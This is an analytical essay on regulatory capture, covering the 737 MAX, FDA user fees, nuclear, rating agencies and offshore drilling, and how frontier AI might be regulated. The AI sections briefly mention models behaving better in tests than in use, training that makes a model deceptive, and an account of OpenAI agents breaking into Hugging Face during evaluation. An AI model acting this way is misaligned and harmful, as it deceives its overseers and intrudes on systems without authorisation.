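- The FAA must approve the individual employees who will act for it and give them advisers inside the agency.
- Managers face penalties for interfering with those employees.
- The FAA must review the assumptions behind a new critical design feature, including how pilots will react, before it delegates findings about that feature.

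The FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again a month earlier, in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots now also need simulator training. The FAA set up a panel of outside experts to review the redesign and another for the 777X, according to a research guide from Union College.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open. One is to update the rule for adding new technology to an old design, as happened with MCAS.

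Boeing also won a change to the 2020 law, which required every airliner certified more than two years after its passage to have a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner line without one, because the FAA had accepted the company's argument that adding it to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. As the deadline approached, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified, and Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. In December 2022 Congress exempted both models, over the objections of crash victims' families.

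In return, Congress required two other safety improvements on every MAX: a further check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. The countdown started when the FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New aircraft must have the improvements within a year and existing ones within three. Boeing's lobbying clearly worked, but this is at most a weak case of capture, because the public got safety improvements in exchange and pilots who move between MAX models will find similar alerts in each.

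### The door plug and Boeing's powers since

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing factory workers had opened the plug to make a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The design was sound, so the 2020 reforms to design approval could not have prevented the accident. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's records.

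The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. This put pressure on the company that fines had not, because a production limit costs much more and lasts until the regulator is satisfied. In 2015 Boeing had agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, when its gross profits over five years exceeded $80 billion. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, and in May 2026 its administrator, Bryan Bedford, backed an increase to 47.

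Boeing has also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, which it lost after the crashes. FAA inspectors took over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, reports that Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks in September 2025. After eight months the FAA said that it had seen comparable production quality whichever of them signed, and in July 2026 it restored Boeing's full authority.

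Having FAA and Boeing inspectors alternate weeks was a sensible test, because both saw aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them, and may become less careful once the comparison ends. The test also concerned finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure was in approving a design. In 2025, the FAA granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's broader authority to make findings on the agency's behalf.

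There is still pressure on the employees who use that authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who represented the FAA to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. The colleague had refused, as they should have, but the system still depends on employees resisting their own employer. Bedford told Shepardson that he aimed to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the rules for Boeing. That could give the FAA better information or make it more sympathetic to Boeing's schedule.

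### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA could not certify an airliner without it. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know its aircraft better than any visiting official could, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation broadly endorsed the system in January 2020, and that May the FAA published a plan to act on the committee's findings, according to the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

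The MAX case supports the argument about expertise. Boeing employees acting for the FAA noticed the risk of a single bad sensor years before the first crash, but they raised it only with the company, so the agency could not use what they knew. Elwell's figures are a good argument against abolishing delegation, but they do not show that the FAA had to delegate findings about a new flight-control system or let Boeing choose who made them.

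The accident record is the defenders' best evidence. In the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%. From 2010 to 2018, when airlines made more than 10 million flights a year, only one passenger died in an accident on a US carrier. These figures would be unlikely if the FAA had left safety entirely to the industry. But much of the long-term improvement came before the FAA began its broader delegation system in 2005, and better engines, training and accident investigation also contributed.

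These figures also exclude the two MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights before it was grounded, so it had about four fatal accidents per million flights, many times the rate of the previous 737. This shows that a safe industry can still produce a very unsafe aircraft. The American record has since worsened too. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though that accident concerned air traffic control and helicopter routes, not aircraft certification.

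### Why the two kinds of regulation failed differently

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept fares high through formal, public decisions, and anyone could compare those fares with the ones in California. It had plenty of information about the airlines and used it to protect them. The evidence of the FAA's failure over MCAS was in test results and safety assessments that few people outside Boeing had read, so passengers learned of the failure only after aircraft had crashed.

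The companies' interests differed too. Established airlines gained every year from the Board's refusal to admit competitors. Boeing gained in the short run from a cheaper aircraft, an earlier delivery and less training, and its managers had deadlines to meet. In the long run it did not gain from dangerous software, since the crashes cost it more than $20 billion. The harm was easier to overlook because no one intended it.

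The remedies differed for the same reason. Once Congress removed the Board's controls, new airlines could enter the market and offer lower fares. Removing safety certification would not have helped passengers, because they can't inspect flight-control systems the way they compare fares. The FAA needed more independence and better information, and both cost money that is hard to justify while nothing is going wrong. In early October 2018, after almost a decade with a single passenger death, Congress passed a law that extended delegation further, with Boeing's support, and the Lion Air crash came 24 days after the president signed it.

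## How did drug, nuclear, financial and offshore regulators handle industry pressure?

In four other American industries, the usual remedies for industry pressure only partly worked. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. The agency now decides much faster, but this may have reduced safety somewhat. Nuclear power and offshore drilling each had a single agency that both promoted and policed the industry, as the FAA did in aviation until 1996. The government broke up both agencies after their failures. In finance, bond issuers still pay the agencies that rate their bonds, as they did before the 2008 crisis.

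### Medicines

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective. The company tests the drug on animals, then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and benefit in patients. The FDA bases its decision on these results and manufacturing data. It can later demand more trials, change the label or remove the drug from the market.

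Congress built this system mostly in response to disasters. The 1906 drug law let the government act only against products already on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and a year later Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also required them to show that a drug was effective, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries.

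By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was delay. Companies lost sales while their patents ran down, and people with AIDS were dying before new treatments reached them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and in return the FDA commits to deadlines, generally six to ten months for a decision. The fees do not guarantee approval.

Reviews did speed up. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says the average review took more than 29 months in 1992, while the median approval time is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fee law alone. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) also found that the money had paid for more reviewers and brought drugs to patients sooner. But an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think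 tank, pointed out that there was little evidence that budgets had affected review speed before 1992. The deadlines, or the political pressure behind them, may have mattered as much as the money.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. GAO found that a larger share of drugs left the market for safety reasons after the law, though the size of the increase depended on the years compared. A later study, reported by the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law received a serious warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% before. These comparisons can't separate the effects of the fees from those of other changes, such as changes in the kinds of drugs companies were developing.

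The deadlines allow a better test because researchers can compare drugs approved under the same law. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the volume on regulatory capture, and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. The result could also mean that drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer to review and are riskier regardless of the deadline.

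In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson and Berndt estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimate of years lost relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and such reports miss many cases. The published version of the study counted 1,349 deaths linked to Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004.

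David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead used medical records to estimate in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these patients died, as national figures suggested, Vioxx killed roughly 39,000 to 62,000 people. At about 16 years of life lost per death, between 630,000 and a million years of life would have been lost to Vioxx alone, far more than the estimated benefit of faster reviews.

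An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model. Vioxx is evidence against the fee law only if a slower review would have kept it off the market. That is possible, since in 2000, the year after the approval, a large Merck trial found more heart attacks among Vioxx users.

The fees also gave companies a regular chance to bargain with their regulator. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues report in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (2026) that fees covered more than 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how to use the money and send Congress a letter of commitments.

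The FDA holds separate meetings for the public, but Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 attendees at the meetings for the current agreement (2023 to 2027) had ties to drug companies. These ties make the meetings a poor counterweight to the private talks, though they do not prove that a patient group speaks for its sponsor, because patients have their own reasons to want new drugs quickly. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier research suggesting that repeated renegotiation has increased industry influence and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical evidence.

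The next agreement would run from 2028 to 2032. The FDA released the proposed letter in August 2026. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that it followed more than a year of negotiations with industry and consultations with others. The letter must reach Congress by 15 January 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that an FDA official does not expect the midterm results to prevent renewal. Congress has a strong reason to renew, since the agency would otherwise lose most of its money for reviewing drugs.

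If the fees have pushed the FDA too far towards speed, this would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because patients would still be worse off with no drug review at all. Even weak capture is uncertain, since patients can also die when approvals are delayed.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and expected the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the industry and keep it safe. Much of the pressure came from inside the commission, which had staked its reputation on the technology. In the mid-1960s, work on updating its main accident study suggested that a severe accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the update, and the papers came out only in 1973. Around the same time, long public hearings revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would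 work.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Many of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split.

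The NRC tightened its rules after that accident, and the complaint gradually reversed. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. It spent about $500 million preparing the application and getting it through review. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Both measures restored some of the concern for the industry's growth that Congress had removed in 1974.

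Strict regulation only partly explains why the United States has built so few reactors. Utilities were cancelling orders before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but opened about seven years late, at more than twice the planned cost. Construction problems and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, caused much of the delay.

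The NRC has also been too lenient at times. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection. A few months later workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money.

### Credit ratings

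A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave official status to certain agencies' ratings, and regulators used them to decide how much capital financial firms needed and which bonds some funds could buy. The government had in effect delegated part of its judgement to private companies.

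Credit rating agencies were under pressure because issuers could take their business elsewhere. A bank that packaged home loans into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous, so an agency with stricter standards risked losing the fee.

Moody's began charging bond issuers before S&P did, which provides unusually good evidence of how the source of payment affects ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings on average. When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

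Similar incentives existed in a much larger market before the 2008 financial crisis. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, securities built from other debts. One leading agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger share of a deal than its own model supported. The deals with the largest excess later suffered the worst downgrades. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities were eventually downgraded.

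Bad forecasts also contributed, since many banks bought these securities for themselves and lost heavily. But forecasting errors do not explain why S&P's ratings rose when issuers began paying for them.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each deal of this kind, so that issuers could not choose their own. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required only a study, and the SEC never set up such a board. The act also created an SEC office to inspect the agencies and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle federal and state claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017. Issuers still choose and pay most agencies.

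### Offshore drilling

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. It brought in about $13 billion a year, so a safety rule that slowed drilling also threatened the agency's most visible success. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in one of the agency's revenue programmes had accepted gifts from oil companies.

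The agency was also short of staff and time. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and the law gave it 30 days to decide on a company's exploratory drilling plan.

In the early 1990s the agency considered requiring companies to run safety management systems, like those the FAA now requires of airlines, but settled for a voluntary programme. It proposed a binding rule in 2009. BP objected to such detailed regulation and said voluntary programmes were working. The rule was still not in force on 20 April 2010, when a BP well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil leaked into the Gulf for 87 days. The government adopted the rule that October.

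The delay to this rule is a strong candidate for corrosive capture, although BP already had a safety management system and the rule might not have prevented the blowout. In a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Christopher Carrigan doubts that capture explains the agency's overall record. Presidents and Congress had wanted more domestic oil and more revenue for decades, and the agency delivered both. On that account, elected politicians' priorities caused much of the failure.

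By October 2011 the government had replaced the agency with three bodies, one each for revenue, leasing and safety. The new safety bureau no longer had to raise money, but separation alone did not make it effective. GAO found in 2016 that the bureau's reorganisation had left long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. The bureau's rules also changed with the presidency, as it tightened its standards for controlling wells in 2016, relaxed them in 2019 and restored some of them in 2023.

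### What the four cases have in common

Governments removed an open conflict of interest in nuclear power and offshore drilling by separating industry promotion from safety regulation, but old habits and staff shortages persisted. Reform tended to follow disasters, when voters were paying attention. Companies had more influence in quieter years, and in finance they kept the right to choose their rating agency even after a crisis.

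Company fees are not consistently linked to lenient regulation in these cases, though they are often blamed for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and they complain that it is slow.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Can the company choose another reviewer? | Time limit | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Mostly drug companies | No | Six to ten months for most drugs | Too fast, or still too slow |
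| NRC | Mostly nuclear companies | No | No firm limit before 2025 | Too strict |
| Rating agencies | Mostly bond issuers | Yes | Set by the deal | Too generous |
| Minerals Management Service | Congress and income from leases | No | 30 days for an exploration plan | Too lenient |

Industry payment is most dangerous when the company can also choose its reviewer. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its application and fee to another American regulator. The difference between the FDA and the NRC probably has more to do with deadlines and who wants a quick decision than with fees. Patients campaign for faster drug approvals, while people living near a proposed reactor are more likely to ask for delay. The FDA also negotiates its performance goals with the industry, whereas the NRC sets its fees by regulation.

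### Would drug-style approval work for frontier AI?

At the May 2023 hearing where Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a regime like the FDA's. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of regime approval regulation and define it as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This gives the company reason to test more, because the regulator's standard is probably higher than its own, and to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product.

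By that definition, a veto alone does not make a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counts the federal government's 2026 steps as one, but the government published no test that a developer could pass.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for medicines, and find that frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
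|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule, which stays the same | Further training or added software can change a model's risks |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor answers for each drug | Few leading developers, but many deployers |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, that trials can count | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials involving outside doctors and statisticians | Developers share incomplete and inconsistent information |
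| Visible development | Hard to market a drug in secret | Large training runs are detectable, but small or foreign ones may not be |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | Still at an early stage |

They consider measurement and enforcement the greatest obstacles. Researchers can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients in a drug trial, but they have no comparable sample of AI catastrophes to study. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Official stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may behave better in a test than in use.

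Enforcement is difficult even for medicines. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier working paper, cites a study of drugs approved between 2013 and 2016. By late 2020, more than seven in ten of the follow-up commitments attached to those approvals were delayed. An AI regulator that approved models on condition of later tests could have the same trouble.

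AI models also differ from drugs in the risk they pose before release. A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal and use an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run. Requiring approval only before release would not cover the evaluation stage, when the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened.

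They suggest that approval may work better in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. This condition bears directly on capture, because companies can also organise most easily in that kind of industry. Carpenter argued in 2004 that a drug regulator can end up protecting established producers without being captured, so an approval system that favoured the leading AI developers would not by itself prove capture.

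Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that governments could first learn from lighter duties, such as registration and incident reporting, much as drug regulation developed over decades. They accept that the main weakness of this approach is that the first catastrophe might be too severe to recover from.

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more favourable. It draws on 20 expert interviews and compares large AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with outside audits, and a second approval for some high-risk applications. Developers would have to prove their models are safe, and regulators could withdraw a model later.

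Merlin Stein, who wrote the study with Connor Dunlop, told Hendrix (2023) in the interview *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA had developed over a hundred years but that AI regulators did not have that long. He also cited an estimate that the EU's duties for the riskiest models would add less than 2% to costs. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of full approval, which would be more demanding.

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that high compliance costs could favour large companies and that reliance on industry expertise could lead to capture. It proposes independent experts and mandatory industry fees as safeguards, but does not analyse the FDA's political economy. The drug and nuclear cases suggest that mandatory fees can pay for a serious regulator. The drug case also suggests that companies gain influence if they can renegotiate the regulator's goals whenever the fees are renewed.

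The Cato Institute (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government disliked. A published test would limit both favouritism and retaliation, because outsiders could check decisions against it. The most serious objection to the institute's plan is Carpenter and Ezell's, about measurement. A developer can't prove that a model is safe until someone decides what counts as proof, and developers now know the most about how to test their own models.

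## Should AI rules target applications, models or developers?

No single target covers every serious risk from AI. Rules on applications work well for harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair hiring, but they can't address dangers that exist before anyone has built a product. Rules on models or their developers can address those dangers, but they do little to ensure that an employer or a hospital uses AI properly. Product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries their products cause, is a fourth option, but it excludes many kinds of loss.

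Legislators can choose one target to determine which companies fall under a law and another to determine what the law requires of them. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold, but it also regulates how they run their business. The California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*, shows that the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it can include the theft of a model that no customer has used.

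### The case for use-based rules

Supporters of use-based rules argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing what people will do with it. Andrew Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if the law held motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, manufacturers would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. He adds that an inspector cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI start-ups, was writing against SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed.

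In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the point more precisely with phishing emails. Such an email might tell someone to click on a link before a deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing these emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary ones too, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of malicious addresses instead. They see the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work.

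The motor comparison leaves out the expertise that a capable model supplies. Using a motor in a bomb requires knowing how to build the bomb, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws may need little more than an instruction. The final version of SB 1047 also would not have made developers liable for every harmful use, since it required only reasonable care.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images of children. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. This is a better guide for legislators than a general rule that safety measures belong in one or the other.

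Use-based rules also let existing regulators apply what they know. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, already governs how AI tools handle patient data, even though it predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine. In *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, Ng welcomes the Federal Trade Commission's decision not to pursue model developers over fake reviews. He doubts that a model could tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

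But a regulator that understands hiring may know little about how developers train models, and ten regulators may each have to investigate the same model. Use-based rules can also cost more than their supporters expect, because far more companies use AI than develop it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, health care or other services.

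Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that an employer would have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted as a user, but a larger employer would have had this problem. A narrower definition of "decision" could have solved most of the problem, so the example is better evidence against the bill's drafting than against use-based rules in general.

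Another argument is that tests before release cannot cover every use. Ion Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, points out that testers would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting and every tool the model might use, including tools that don't exist yet. He argues that the state punishes people for the crimes they commit, not for being able to commit them. He wants independent assessors to check continuously how AI systems behave in use, with some legal protection for companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly. Stoica is a Berkeley professor and the executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models and could gain business if continuous evaluation were required.

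A test can be useful without predicting every use of a model. If a model breaks into a realistic computer network during a test, the developer knows it can do this, regardless of who uses it later. The developer learns less from a failed attempt, for the reasons Stoica gives. He would keep testing and certification as a baseline, so his argument supports adding checks after release, not dropping the ones before it. His comparison with people is limited because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. He also acknowledges that states require doctors and drivers to qualify in advance.

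The remaining complaint is that model-based rules burden research and open-weight release, as John deVadoss argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. Ng made a similar case in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). He praised the EU's planned rules for software that sorts job applications but objected to the reporting duties for developers of foundation models, including those who only wanted to publish their code. Andreessen Horowitz adds in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but doesn't regulate how companies make hammers. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would save money under the approach it recommends.

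A high threshold spares most researchers and small developers, so this complaint matters mainly for the most powerful open-weight models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that restricting these models would delay the spread of their capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully, and security experts could look for weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids.

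That is a good argument for resilience but a weaker one against all release rules. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. Three months would be valuable to a hospital only if it used them to repair its systems. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which makes their wider case, doesn't oppose regulation in general either. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that its argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

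### The case for model-based rules

A general-purpose model has more uses than any legislature could list. Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Canadian legislators that people might use the same system in health care one day and space exploration the next, according to openparliament.ca. He compared regulating each use as it appears to a losing game of whac-a-mole. He still wanted application-level rules for many risks and model-level rules for the more extreme ones.

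Some dangers exist before there is a product to regulate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast two kinds of safety work. Engineers normally assess a self-driving car in the conditions where it will drive, including the roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study frontier models ask whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever its application. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if training makes a model deceptive, its users will have little chance of noticing and may be the people it deceives.

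In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while they were being evaluated. A rule limited to applications would not have covered them, because no end application was involved. A model-based rule could have covered them if it applied during training and testing.

People who intend to misuse AI are unlikely to obey a rule about its use. Someone planning a biological attack already risks a very long prison sentence, so also banning the use of AI for it would do little to deter them. Punishing the attacker afterwards is a reasonable response to a hammer attack, which can hurt only a few people, but a poor response to an attack that could kill thousands.

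The company that runs the model may be able to stop a malicious user earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think that finding such users from their past requests is much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. They would require anyone who hosts an open or closed model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This duty would often fall on a cloud company that neither trained the model nor built an application with it.

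A defect may also be cheapest to fix at its source. Suppose 2,000 companies sell products that rely on a model that leaks private information in response to certain wording. If each company spends $20,000 on a workaround, the total is $40 million, while the developer might repair the model for $1 million. Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. For the leak, that is the developer. For phishing, it may be the email service, because the developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by blocking legitimate ones too.

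Repairs to a model also have limits. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* notes that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training in ways its developers did not anticipate. It warns that each company can reduce the hazards in its own component without reducing the harm to people, because the harm often comes from how components, organisations and users interact.

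### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

SB 1047 and SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research finding that a model becomes especially likely to cause a catastrophe at that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the figure rather arbitrary. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

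Reasoning models have made training compute a less reliable proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Reasoning models also do better when given more time to think, so they can become more capable after release without further training. A developer can also run dozens of small models as a team, and a threshold applied to each model separately doesn't measure what they can do together.

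Even counting the operations is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for the initial training run, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and another 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data.

| What the law counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus generating the training data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

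SB 53 partly settles what counts toward the compute threshold by including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several harder questions. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, so the law must specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A model may keep learning after release. A covered model may also produce a more efficient design for its successor, which then falls below the threshold. Legislators could answer all these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

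Legislators could instead define the covered models by what they can do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This would target the danger more directly, but experts still disagree about how to measure many such capabilities. It would also give developers a reason not to test for them, since a company that didn't test wouldn't find out that the law applied to its model.

The distinction between AI models and AI systems also complicates the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which it treats as separate from the models inside them. A developer could therefore dispute whether it has to report a dangerous event involving its model.

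These weaknesses make thresholds a bad way to decide which models are safe. Thresholds are still a reasonable way to choose which models deserve a closer look, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers based on their size. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

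The proposal compares AI developers to banks and insurers. It makes sense to regulate drugs one by one, because a finished drug does not usually become more dangerous if its manufacturer later makes a mistake. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used model needs constant protection against new attacks and its developer keeps changing it.

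They give several examples of dangers that a rule about individual models would miss:

- A foreign government steals an unpublished training method and uses it to build its own models.
- An employee sabotages the systems that are supposed to keep the company's models safe.
- A developer uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, alongside other software and models.
- A very capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge works with a weaker model that has it.

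An entity-based law would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers often improve a system by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define which changes create one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in its models, and sooner if it made a decision likely to raise the risk substantially.

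The proposal covers what to regulate but leaves open how strict the rules should be, which is most of the dispute over regulation. The rules could require only disclosure, or also a chief risk officer and outside auditors, or even constant inspections like those at a nuclear plant. Ball, who joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, write that they might themselves disagree about how strict to be.

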